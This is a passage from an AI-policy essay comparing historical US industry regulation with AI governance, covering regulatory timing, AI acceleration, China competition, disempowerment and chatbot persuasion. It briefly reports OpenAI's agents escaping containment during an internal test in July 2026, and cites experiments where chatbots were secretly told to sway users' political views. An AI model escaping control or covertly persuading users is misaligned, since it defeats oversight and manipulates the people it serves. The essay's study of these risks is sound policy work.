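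The ruling may have mattered less than the slow growth of a coalition. Poole and Rosenthal (1993), in *The Enduring Nineteenth-Century Battle for Economic Regulation*, analysed every House vote on railway regulation from 1878 to 1887. Before 1884, support was unstable. After that, members' general views on large corporations predicted their votes better than their districts' economic interests did. Regulation gained a majority once it became part of an older quarrel between the South and northern business. In July 1886 the House chose the stricter of two bills by 134 to 104. Members from the former Confederacy supported it 57 to 4, and without them it would have lost 100 to 77.

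The Act created the Interstate Commerce Commission, which could reject an unjust rate but not set a new one. Its orders took effect immediately only if companies chose to obey, so companies appealed against almost all of them. Judges insisted on rehearing each case from the start, which gave companies a reason to withhold evidence from the commission and produce it in court. In 1897 the Supreme Court ruled that the commission could not set rates, and in a second case it made the ban on overcharging for short journeys useless.

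Congress strengthened the law in 1906, after a series of unpopular rate increases. The Hepburn Act let the commission set maximum rates and gave its rulings the force of law. It also required standard bookkeeping, and the commission hired professional staff to examine the accounts, according to the Theodore Roosevelt Center's *The Hepburn Act*. Effective regulation came almost forty years after the first bills.

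### Standard Oil

John D. Rockefeller's Standard Oil controlled 90% of the American oil business by 1879, according to the ABA Journal. States sued it repeatedly, with little effect. The Sherman Act of 1890 gave the federal government a law against monopolies, but the Justice Department did not use it against Standard Oil until 1906. By then the journalist Ida Tarbell had published a damaging history of the company, and President Theodore Roosevelt had ordered an investigation. In 1911 the Supreme Court ordered the company to split into 34 parts.

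The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, considers this a mistake. New competitors had already cut Standard's share of refining below 70%. Tarbell's brother was treasurer of a rival, Pure Oil, and supplied her with information. The same shareholders owned all the new companies, and Rockefeller's fortune grew from about $300 million to more than $900 million by the end of 1913.

Standard's falling market share and Rockefeller's growing fortune suggest that the break-up came late and did little to weaken the company's owners. The fact that the information came from Pure Oil, a rival, doesn't count for much, because a rival's evidence can be true. Cato also mentions a benefit of the break-up that fits poorly with its conclusion. Standard's headquarters had refused to fund large-scale use of a process that more than doubled the gasoline from each barrel of oil, but the Indiana branch approved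 it after becoming independent.

Breaking up a frontier developer might help innovation in the same way, but it would be a poor way to make AI safer because it would add another competitor to the race.

### Medicines

A Connecticut congressman introduced one of the first broad bills on impure food and drugs in 1881, two years after the idea first reached Congress. Young's *The Long Struggle for the Law* describes how reputable food companies asked for such a law because cheap, adulterated products were undercutting them. One jam maker complained of having to "manufacture differently for each state". Whiskey blenders and makers of patent medicines opposed the bills, mostly by quietly obstructing them in Congress.

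Harvey Wiley, the chief chemist at the US Department of Agriculture, built a coalition of women's clubs, doctors, state officials, journalists and sympathetic businesses to push for a federal food and drug law. From 1902 he ran what newspapers called the "Poison Squad" experiments, which tested the effects of food preservatives. His coalition still could not get a bill through both chambers of Congress. In 1906 Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* described the filth in Chicago's meatpacking plants, and meat sales fell by half. Congress then passed a meat inspection law and the Food and Drugs Act, and President Theodore Roosevelt signed both on the same day.

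The 1906 Act mainly regulated labels, and the government had to prove its case after a product was on sale. *Promoting Safe & Effective Drugs for 100 Years* (Meadows, 2006) describes Banbar, a weed extract that a former shirt salesman sold as a treatment for diabetes. Prosecutors showed the jury death certificates of diabetics who had taken it. The jury still found for the seller, because a 1912 amendment required proof that he intended to defraud.

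A stronger bill, introduced in 1933, stalled until 107 people died from Elixir Sulfanilamide, a medicine containing a chemical related to antifreeze. The 1938 law made companies show that a drug was safe before selling it, but a drug was approved automatically if the FDA did not respond in time. In 1962, after the thalidomide disaster in other countries, Congress ended automatic approval and required companies to prove that their drugs worked.

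The political scientist Daniel Carpenter rejects the idea that disasters alone produced these laws. In *Reputation and Power*, he argues that the FDA's power came mainly from its reputation for competence and vigilance. A former FDA employee's review of the book in *Asterisk* retells two of its stories. The sulfanilamide deaths received little coverage until a government report drew attention to a young white girl among the victims. In 1962, a reform bill that the FDA had helped draft was failing in the Senate. Staff of the subcommittee led by the bill's sponsor, Estes Kefauver, leaked the story of how Frances Kelsey had kept thalidomide off the market. The *Washington Post* published it in July, and Congress passed the law by October.

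Drug companies could still win on prices because the public's fear after thalidomide was about safety. *Orphans in the Market* notes that Congress removed most of the provisions in Kefauver's original bill that would have increased price competition.

The FDA became the strongest regulator in any of these cases. It made controlled trials the normal way to test a drug, and no company can sell a new drug in the United States without its approval. Critics say its caution delayed useful treatments, and it also reacted too slowly in 2004 to evidence that the painkiller Vioxx caused heart attacks. The share of Americans who thought the FDA did a good or excellent job of ensuring that drugs were safe and effective fell from 61% in 2000 to 36% in 2006. The agency gained power through its reputation, so damage to that reputation can evidently weaken it. More recently, it has lost an estimated 15%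 of its staff to government cuts.

### Tobacco

The US Surgeon General reported in 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer, but Congress didn't give the FDA authority over cigarettes until 45 years later. Tobacco companies had money and allies from tobacco-growing states. Deaths from smoking were also spread out over time, so there was no sudden cluster of deaths that could force Congress to vote.

The tobacco industry also prepared for regulation far in advance. *The Toxic Effects of Cigarette Additives* traces these preparations back to at least 1963, when a Philip Morris executive worried about how food-safety rules might apply to cigarettes. When Massachusetts tried to make companies disclose their ingredients, Philip Morris opposed the effort through trade associations and other businesses. According to *Hiding in the Shadows*, it used polls to find out which other industries would be the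 most useful allies.

The FDA tried to regulate cigarettes in the 1990s, but the industry persuaded the Supreme Court that the agency had no such authority. Lawsuits by the states hurt the industry more. Liggett, the smallest of the main manufacturers, settled separately and handed over internal documents. In 1998 the four largest manufacturers agreed to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years. By 2009 the industry was too unpopular to stop Congress from giving the FDA authority over cigarettes, and the law passed 79 to 17 in the Senate and 307 to 97 in the House, as *Call to Action* records.

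The law lets the FDA set standards for what cigarettes contain, but *Smokers' reactions to FDA regulation of tobacco products* points out that the agency can't eliminate nicotine. In *Compromise or Capitulation?*, Glantz, Barnes and Eubanks (2009) warned that companies could improve their image by calling their products "FDA regulated". Enforcement has also been slow. The FDA announced picture warnings for cigarette packs in 2011, a court struck them down, and lawsuits were still delaying their replacements in December 2022, according to *Support for pictorial health warning labels on cigarette packages*.

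Even so, tobacco control was a great success for public health. About 42% of American adults smoked in 1965, about 21% in 2009 and about 11% in the early 2020s. The rate had already halved by 2009, when the FDA gained the power to regulate tobacco. Much of the decline came from health warnings, cigarette taxes and indoor smoking bans, many of which were introduced by states and cities. A federal law that stopped states from acting on AI would prevent them from playing a similar role.

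### Online platforms

The American Innovation and Choice Online Act would have stopped Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta from favouring their own products on their platforms. As a competition bill, it would not have dealt with most complaints about social media, but it got further than any other attempt by Congress to limit the companies' market power. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it in January 2022 with votes from both parties. The companies and their trade groups had spent almost $95 million on lobbying since 2021, according to the South China Morning Post.

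The full Senate never voted on the bill. The Washington Times (2022) reported that its sponsor, Amy Klobuchar, blamed the time Democrats were giving to a large tax and spending bill. CCIA (2022), a trade group that campaigned against the bill, said it never had the 60 votes it needed because senators worried about privacy, security and prices. Because there was no vote, nobody can check that claim, and senators did not have to choose in public between the companies and the bill's supporters.

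Other federal proposals have had little more success. In 2024 the Senate passed a children's online safety bill by 91 votes to 3, but the House did not vote on it before the session ended. Congress did pass a narrow law in 2025 that requires platforms to remove sexual images published without the subject's consent.

The European Union shows that democracies can pass such a law. Its Digital Markets Act, adopted in 2022, forbids much of the conduct that Klobuchar's bill targeted, and in April 2025 the European Commission used it to fine Apple and Meta a total of €700 million.

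### Did the companies want to be regulated?

In 1965 the historian Gabriel Kolko challenged the usual account of railway regulation. *Railroads and Regulation, 1877–1916* (Harbeson, 1967) reports that Kolko thought the railways were "the most important single advocates of federal regulation", ahead of farmers and other shippers. In his view, they had failed to keep their profits stable by themselves and hoped the government would do it for them. They also, he argued, expected federal regulators to be easier to influence than the states.

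George Stigler turned this kind of suspicion into a general theory in 1971. He argued that industries seek regulation because a government can do things for them that they can't do alone, such as keeping out newcomers. He tested this partly on state limits on truck weights in the early 1930s. States tended to allow heavier trucks where many farmers owned trucks, and where railways carried freight over long distances and so faced less competition from trucks.

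Later railway history supports him. Moore writes in *Trucking Deregulation* that railways were losing business to trucks and lobbied to bring truckers under the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1935. New truckers then needed a certificate from the commission to operate. When the commission began to relax its controls in the late 1970s, the price of sending a full truckload fell by about 25% within five years, according to Econlib.

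But Kolko's account fits the 1887 Act badly. Poole and Rosenthal write that the railways wanted permission to divide traffic among themselves, freedom to set prices on short journeys, and a commission instead of rules enforced by courts. The railways got only the commission, and then appealed against almost everything it did. MasterResource, a free-market blog, quotes the historian Maury Klein's verdict that Kolko's theory of capture "has been pretty thoroughly demolished".

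Railway owners may have accepted regulation because one clear national rule can be worth more to a company than a looser set of conflicting ones. Gilligan, Marshall and Weingast, in *The Economic Incidence of the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887*, used share prices to study who gained from the Act, and concluded that the public-interest and private-interest explanations for it complement each other.

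Tobacco is a harder case for Kolko's critics. In 1999, while the industry was fighting the FDA in court, an internal Philip Morris presentation called it "desirable to work with regulators" on unsettled scientific questions, according to *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence the Food and Drug Administration-Commissioned Institute of Medicine Report Clearing the Smoke*. The company later supported the 2009 law. Its main rivals opposed the law, complaining that its limits on advertising would protect the market leader. They were probably right, but the law also gave the public new protections.

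A rule can therefore be useful even if a company supports it. The 1906 law benefited both honest jam makers and the people who ate jam. Stigler's warning applies best after a law passes, when voters have stopped paying attention but the industry still deals with the regulator every week. The railways' campaign against truckers, for example, came 48 years after the Act that created the commission.

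### What the successes had in common

The table sets these industries beside AI in December 2026.

| Industry | Visible disaster | Organised supporters of regulation | Government body pressing for action | Split in the industry | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railways | None, but unpopular rate increases | Farmers and other shippers | None before 1887 | Disputed | Almost 40 years to the Hepburn Act |
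| Oil | None | Rival companies, reformers | Justice Department from 1906 | Yes | 31 years from the first state lawsuit |
| Medicines | Filthy meat (1906), 107 deaths (1937), thalidomide (1962) | Women's clubs, doctors, scientists | Bureau of Chemistry, later the FDA | Yes, in 1906 | 27 years for the first law, 5 for the second, about 3 for the third |
| Tobacco | None | Health groups, state governments | FDA from the 1990s | Yes | 45 years from the 1964 report |
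| Online platforms | None | Smaller technology firms, campaigners | Justice Department | Yes | No general federal law |
| AI | Escape of OpenAI's agents, with no deaths | Safety groups, unions, some developers' staff | No federal body that licenses models | Yes | About 3 years so far |

Organised support is the only condition present in every case in the table, but it is not enough, since the platform bill had it and still failed. The industry was also divided over that bill, and the Justice Department endorsed it. No disaster preceded the bill. The campaigns against the railways and tobacco companies succeeded without one, but they took decades.

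Disasters mostly shortened the last stage. Congress passed each of the three medicine laws within about nine months of the event that alarmed the public, but each time a bill was already waiting. People who want a strong AI law should write it before the accident that might get it passed. Opponents should also write their own bill in advance, because a frightened legislature will probably use whatever text is available.

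Six industries are too few to establish a rule, and they are famous ones. Democracies have also set limits without waiting for harm. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2026) discusses in vitro fertilisation in Britain, where the first baby conceived this way was born in 1978. Parliament later required licences for embryo research and banned experiments on embryos more than fourteen days after fertilisation, although no disaster had occurred. But the treatment had an unusually clear purpose, which made limits easier to agree on, and no industry as rich as AI stood to lose from them.

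### Where AI differs

AI meets several of the conditions better than most of these industries did at a similar stage. Its leading companies disagree in public, and some of their employees have asked for government action. Congress has detailed drafts to work from. Voters already dislike the industry, though mainly because of data centres, and in the midterms they elected new representatives who have promised to do something about those.

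The July 2026 accident resembles the early warnings in medicine, because OpenAI could report what its agents had done and other companies could learn from it. But the accident hurt nobody, most voters probably never heard of it, and it persuaded AI researchers more than it did Congress.

The United States also lacks an equivalent of the FDA for AI. Wiley could test preservatives in his own department, but an official who wants to test a frontier model needs its developer's cooperation. *Silicon Sovereigns* reports that companies released all but three of the dozens of significant AI models that Stanford University tracked in 2022. Officials at New York's planned oversight office could build expertise and a reputation, as those in Wiley's bureau did, but the office will start small and have authority only within the state.

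Weak legal powers for regulators would make this worse. Anthropic's leaked bill would have let a court decide, without deferring to the government's experts, whether to block a model. Congress made much the same mistake when it set up the railway commission in 1887. It later changed the law to stop the overcharging that bad rulings had allowed, but a bad ruling on AI might let a company release a model that nobody could recall.

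The most important difference between medicines and AI is in the harm they could do. In 1937 the FDA could identify the poison, trace the unsold bottles and seize them, and Congress could then write a law to cover later drugs. Many AI accidents will also be small enough to survive and study. If they get worse gradually, legislators will have several chances to act, as they did in 1906, 1937 and 1962, but they may have none if the first serious failure of a very capable system is also the worst. The history of medicines can't show which is more likely, because each new drug was a separate product and none could copy itself.

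Even the quickest success, the 1962 drug law, depended on earlier work. It passed about three years after Kefauver's first hearings, but it strengthened an agency that had been reviewing the safety of new drugs since 1938. An AI regulator created in 2027 would be closer to the railway commission created in 1887, which for its first 19 years lacked the power to make companies obey it.

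## Can politics act quickly and widely enough?

Railways worked much the same way in 1906 as in 1887, so the federal commission's new powers were still useful when Congress finally granted them. AI models change far more in two years than railways did in those nineteen. American AI developers also compete with Chinese firms that American law can't bind. Some writers expect AI to weaken the voters who would have to demand better laws.

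### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, who studied technology policy at the University of Aston in England, described the problem of timing in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, a government could change it cheaply, but nobody can foresee its effects well enough to know what to change. By the time the harm is obvious, people depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples was the car. Early in the twentieth century, a British royal commission worried most about the dust cars raised from untarred roads. When smog and traffic deaths became the bigger problem, whole cities had already grown up around driving.

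European officials faced the same difficulty with the AI Act, which they proposed 19 months before ChatGPT appeared. Reversing course can be even harder with AI than with cars. Nobody can recall an open-weight model, because anyone may have kept a copy.

Collingridge advised governments to prefer decisions they can correct later. A company can withdraw a model that it offers only through its own servers, so a regulator could reasonably allow this kind of access sooner than the release of the weights, which is hard to reverse. The same advice applies to laws, since a bad rule gains defenders who make it harder to repeal.

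### How far does AI advance while a law is pending?

Recent AI laws have taken between two and seven years from the first proposal to the date when companies must obey them.

| Law | First proposed | Duties apply from | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's RAISE Act | March 2025 | January 2027 | 22 |
| California's SB 1047, then SB 53 | February 2024 | January 2026 | 23 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | April 2021 | August 2025 | 52 |
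| EU AI Act, most high-risk uses (after the delay) | April 2021 | December 2027 | 80 |

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures their progress by the length of the tasks they can complete, based on how long a skilled person would take. It originally estimated that task length doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. A forum post on METR's 2026 update, *METR Time Horizons*, puts the newer rate at tenfold a year. Over California's 23 months, task length would grow about tenfold at the old rate and about eightyfold at the new one.

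METR's researchers spent about 11 weeks on Anthropic's internal data, including the test scores of unreleased models, and interviewed roughly 15 employees for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the company had made as much progress on benchmarks in a year as in the previous two. METR ruled out growth in computing power as the explanation. It tentatively estimated that help from AI itself accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, as Lorica (2026) explains in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from continuing for another year.

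The doubling is uncertain. Lorica notes that METR's estimates ran from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when it included other companies' models. Most of the tasks had clear answers, so the results may be a poor guide to messier work. Outsiders also can't check most of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it. The company said the information could help other developers go faster. That is a good reason to keep it from competitors but not from Congress, which could subpoena it, as Mowshowitz (2026) recommends in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

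If METR's central estimate is right, AI now advances as far on such tasks during two years of lawmaking as it used to in four years. Even in the nine months that Congress needed after each of the medicine disasters, AI would advance as far as it used to in eighteen months.

Some laws go out of date faster than others. A duty to report serious incidents within 72 hours works as well when models are ten times more capable, but a rule that names a particular training method or a fixed amount of computing power may miss the most dangerous models within a year or two. Governments can also act quickly when they already have the power. The Commerce Department needed no new law to impose the export controls that led Anthropic to suspend two models in 2026, but that also meant Congress did not vote on the controls.

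### Laws that change without a new vote

Legislators can keep a law current by setting its aims and letting an agency update the details. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. The European Commission can change that number unless the Parliament or the member governments object.

Delegation moves important decisions to unelected officials, and to the less public setting where Stigler and Culpepper expect industry to do best. It may also be slower than expected. American agencies usually have to publish a draft rule and consider comments, which often takes more than a year, and companies can then sue. Since a Supreme Court decision in 2024, judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law, so Congress would have to state clearly which powers it is delegating.

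Legislators could also write strict duties now that apply only when a model reaches a measured level of ability. A law could require outside approval for any model that helps an amateur make a biological weapon, or for any company whose AI doubles the speed of its own research. Legislators then wouldn't have to predict when models will become that capable. A technolibertarian might also prefer such a law, because it doesn't restrict weaker models.

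Anthropic's safety policy uses thresholds of this kind, and measuring whether they have been crossed has already proved hard. In May 2026 METR (2026) judged that one of the company's risk reports did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because of weaknesses in a survey about how people used the models. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought they might already have crossed an early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom Mowshowitz quotes, concluded in November that Anthropic had crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Days later the company said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, but it based this on what it expected from future models.

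So experts with unusual access to one cooperative company could still disagree about whether it had crossed a line, and a company facing a legal penalty would have more reason to dispute the result. The problem may get worse, since Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant abilities are becoming harder to measure. Regulators would also need to test unreleased models because, as Mowshowitz points out, someone looking only at public models could have argued that the pace of progress had not changed, apart from one jump.

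A law can account for uncertain measurements by requiring companies to prove that their models are below the threshold, much as drug companies must prove that a drug is safe. This would catch more of the dangerous models but also delay more of the harmless ones.

### Would regulation hand the lead to China?

Companies and officials often argue that if the United States slows down, China will overtake it, and the world will get the same dangerous technology from a less democratic government. A simple game shows when this argument works.

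Suppose a country that races alone gains 10 points from its lead, and the other country loses 10. If both race, neither gets ahead. Each country that races also adds five percentage points to the chance of a disaster in which both countries would lose 100 points each. Each country's racing therefore lowers both countries' expected results by 5 points. The table lists the American result first, then the Chinese one.

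| | China restrains itself | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **The US restrains itself** | 0, 0 | −15, +5 |
| **The US races** | +5, −15 | −10, −10 |

The US and China face the same prisoner's dilemma as the AI labs. The US does better by racing, whether China restrains itself (5 points instead of 0) or races (−10 instead of −15). The same is true for China, so both race and lose 10 points, although both would score 0 if they restrained themselves.

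Now suppose each racer adds 15 percentage points to the chance of disaster. A country that races alone gains 10 points from its lead but loses 15 in expected harm, for a net loss of 5. If China is already racing, the US ends up at −30 by joining and −25 by staying out. Each country now does better by holding back, whatever the other does. The China argument therefore depends on whether a lead is worth more than the danger a country adds by racing for it, and pointing out that China will race doesn't settle that.

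Verification can change the result even in the first version of the game. Suppose both countries promise restraint, but each will start racing if inspectors catch the other cheating. A country that cheats gains 5 points if nobody notices and loses 10 if inspectors catch it. On average, cheating loses points once inspectors catch more than one cheat in three. But if a lead were worth 50 points, an unnoticed cheat would gain 45, and inspectors would have to catch more than four in five. Inspections therefore need to be far better when countries expect the winner to dominate the world than when they expect an ordinary commercial advantage. Inspectors could probably find a large data centre, which uses as much power as a city, more easily than an improvement in software.

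The numbers are invented, and the game exaggerates the choice by treating every rule as a decision to stop racing. An audit that delays a model by two weeks uses up only a small part of a lead of several months.

The United States leads China in computing power. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, which is in Tennessee. This comparison covers only two sites, but the causes of the gap affect China more generally. Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones use more energy for the same work. American export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment contribute to this shortage, so the lead that opponents of regulation want to protect depends partly on regulation.

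Chinese open-weight models are better evidence for the other side. They are the best open-weight models available and trail the strongest American models by only some months. American companies including Airbnb and DoorDash use them, according to a congressional report described in The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). The two Republican committee chairs who wrote the report warned that removing the models later would take years, which is another example of Collingridge's dilemma. If American rules made American models much more expensive, more companies would probably switch. A law could limit this switching by covering the models that businesses use as well as those that American companies train.

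The short gap also makes a lead less valuable. If Chinese developers can copy an American advance within months, racing ahead gives the United States only a brief advantage before both countries have the more dangerous technology. China also regulates AI. Since 2023 it has required public chatbots to pass a security assessment, although the rules are largely about censorship. Its government might refuse an agreement on dangerous models, but the existence of Chinese AI companies doesn't show that it would.

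### Would firms move abroad?

Companies sometimes threaten to leave rather than obey a new law. In May 2023 Sam Altman said OpenAI might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act. Within days he said the company had no plans to leave.

A company can rarely avoid AI laws by moving its head office, because many of them apply wherever it sells its product. The EU's rules cover American developers with European customers, and New York's rules apply to models that operate in the state.

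Withholding a product is a more believable threat. In 2024 Meta kept a new version of its Llama model out of the EU, blaming unpredictable regulation. A company loses little by doing this in a small country, but much more in a market the size of the EU or the United States. Small countries therefore have more reason to adopt a larger market's rules than to write their own.

### Will governments still need their citizens?

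Even a government with good laws and no foreign rival might stop caring what its citizens want. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that this could happen without any AI system seizing power. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) makes a similar argument about the incentives of governments and companies. Both start from the claim that powerful institutions treat people reasonably well partly because they need them.

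Kulveit and colleagues point to taxes, armies and the law as sources of people's leverage over the state. States that needed educated workers built schools, and states that needed willing soldiers and taxpayers extended political rights. Soldiers can also refuse orders. A coup in Moscow collapsed in August 1991 partly because troops would not storm the Russian parliament. But people also have leverage as voters. Pensioners do little paid work, yet politicians are afraid to cut pensions because pensioners vote. A pessimist could reply that pensioners' votes count only because working people run the courts, count the ballots and staff the police.

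The next claim is that AI will make people much less necessary. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, and workers moved to other tasks. AI might learn those too, and companies that kept people in charge would lose to companies that did not. Drago and Laine expect the replacement of workers to begin with freezes on entry-level hiring and then move up each company through layoffs.

There is little sign of such a large change yet. Kulveit and colleagues note that labour's share of American GDP stayed at around 60% for over a century. International Business Times reports in *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) that a narrower measure, employee pay and benefits, fell to 49.6% of the economy's income in the third quarter of 2026. The year is on course to be the first below half since records began in 1929, but this is a small step towards an economy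 without workers. Legislators could also reserve some jobs, such as judge or police officer, for people.

The most disputed claim is that a government which no longer needs its people will neglect them. The evidence comes from "rentier states", countries whose governments live on income from oil or other resources instead of taxes. Many are autocracies that spend money on keeping powerful groups loyal. Norway is the usual counterexample, because it was already a stable democracy when it found oil and has shared the proceeds widely. Today's democracies would also start with working institutions. But Norway still needs its people as workers, soldiers and taxpayers, so it isn't a full test of the claim. Although Drago uses the word "curse", he told the Limitless Podcast that powerful institutions would lose their incentive to care about ordinary people, but that neglect was not guaranteed.

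Finally, people would have to be unable to stop the process once they noticed it. Kulveit and colleagues think each loss would make the others harder to resist. Companies that replaced workers with AI would grow richer and could use the money to influence politicians and public opinion. Governments with automated surveillance could break up protests early. Elections would continue, but politicians might rely on AI to tell them which bills to pass and even what the law is.

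This is the weakest part of the argument. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that such accounts all assume technical progress will continue uninterrupted while people lose power. Angry voters might interrupt that progress. Americans blocked data centres in dozens of towns in 2026, when few of them had yet lost a job to AI. Kulveit and colleagues could fairly answer that delaying data centres in some towns is far easier than coordinating a whole economy against its competitors' incentives.

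None of this shows that citizens will lose their leverage, but the possibility affects when they should use it. A strike or a tax revolt works only while someone needs the workers or the taxes. A movement that waits for mass unemployment before demanding strong rules may find that its strongest threats no longer work.

### Can chatbots change voters' minds?

Votes would matter less if the companies that own chatbots could quietly change what voters want. Two recent sets of experiments give very different impressions of how easy that would be.

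*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled people in four experiments covering 18,978 conversations. In the main experiment, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, typically for 14 minutes, and rated it again. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They helped choose the topics, had paid time to prepare, and could win prizes of up to £1,000. The table compares each group's effect with the effect of a non-political chat.

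| Persuader | Average shift, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching against the AI | 9.7 |
| AI | 13.9 |

The AI's advantage came mostly from volume. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted persuasion well, and false claims worked about as well as true ones.

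In another experiment, the AI increased donations to Save the Children, compared with a neutral chat, by more than three times as much as professional fundraisers did. But among people surveyed again after five to ten months, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to ordinary use. They built a chatbot service and recruited 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. After four weeks of normal use, they randomly assigned some participants to eight weeks with a version secretly instructed to argue against their existing view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The others kept the normal chatbot, and some of them had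 one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's opinions vary). One open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question about a $1,500 monthly payment, the hidden persuasion shifted answers by 1 percentage point, which could easily have been chance, and the open conversation shifted them by 21 points.

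The two teams don't really contradict each other, since the single open conversation also had a large effect. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) separates persuasion into receiving a message and accepting it. People in a paid experiment are certain to receive the message. In the eight-week study, the chatbot brought up basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people assigned to it never saw the subject mentioned, even after Velez and colleagues added features to encourage economic topics.

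The rarity of persuasive messages explains only part of the difference. The secret instructions raised the share of people who received at least one such message by 51 percentage points. If those messages had worked as well as an open conversation, the average effect would have been about 0.18, half of 0.36. The actual effect was less than a fifth of that. The hidden arguments were shorter, at about 54 words per conversation compared with 212 in the open one. Some people also saw them weeks before the final survey, so the effect had time to fade.

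A company could try harder to persuade users, but they might notice. Even these brief remarks made people rate the chatbot as slightly more biased and left them less willing to keep using it. But Velez and colleagues tested only one issue and changed only the chatbot's instructions. A company could also train a model to persuade, and even a very small effect could decide a close election if millions of people used the product.

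For now, open persuasion looks like the larger danger. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that chatbots were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements in two survey experiments with 19,145 people. Campaigns already send voters billions of text messages, and an AI could answer every reply. This might help a small charity or a residents' group as much as a rich company, if they can get the same models. But developers decide which positions their models will argue for, so they could favour one side even if both sides paid the same price.

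Auditors could look for hidden persuasion by regularly asking a chatbot the same political questions and comparing its answers. Open persuasion would be easier to find but much harder for a government to limit, because trying to change voters' minds is a normal part of democratic politics.

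## What institutions would be needed to govern advanced AI?

Auditors looking for hidden persuasion by a chatbot would need the right to inspect it and the skill to interpret what they found. Officials trying to prevent a catastrophe would need both, as well as the power to act.

### Four requirements

In OpenAI's accident in July 2026, the agents escaped during a test inside the company, so officials who watched only released products would not have known about them. To prevent the escape, the government would have needed information about what OpenAI was building and using internally, engineers who could judge whether the test environment was secure, and legal authority to stop the test if it was not. Even then, a foreign developer could have run the same test beyond the reach of American law, and its agents could have attacked American companies over the internet.

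A government therefore needs:

- information about what firms are building
- technical staff able to judge it
- legal authority to stop it
- reach across borders

Strength in three of these may not make up for lacking the fourth. When METR studied Anthropic's internal data, for example, it had information and expertise, but it could not have made the company change anything.

### Mandatory disclosure

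A disclosure law defines which companies it covers, usually by their revenue or the computing power they use for training. Each of these companies must publish a plan for preventing catastrophes, report on each new model and tell the government about serious accidents. Officials can fine a company that breaks its own plan. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws of this kind, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares them.

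The Great American AI Act, the June 2026 draft by Obernolte and Trahan, would have extended this approach nationwide. Companies would have had 15 days to report a serious incident, or 24 hours if it put lives at imminent risk, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan.

The chief weakness of disclosure is that companies report on themselves. They may leave out something embarrassing, or argue that an accident does not meet the legal definition. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* relies on the law's purpose and context, as well as its wording, to work out which incidents companies must report.

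The best way to keep companies from hiding accidents is to protect employees who speak up, because an accident that dozens of engineers know about is hard to conceal. The June draft would have let workers punished for reporting a violation get their jobs back with double their lost pay.

Reports tied to a model's release also come too late to help prevent accidents during testing. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that developers add regular public reports on their overall risks, which could cover unreleased models.

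Officials learn more if they can test a model themselves. An executive order of June 2026 encourages developers to give the government 30 days of access before release, down from 90 in earlier drafts, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). But access is voluntary, and the government kept the review framework confidential. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, asked the president to publish it. Without it, outsiders can't tell how thorough the reviews are or what happens when a model does badly.

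Disclosure meets only the first requirement, but every other instrument depends on it.

### Outside audits

The FRONTIER Act shows how compulsory audits might work. Obernolte introduced it on 23 July 2026 as H.R. 9925, with Trahan among the cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Most of what the bill kept from the June draft concerns frontier models.

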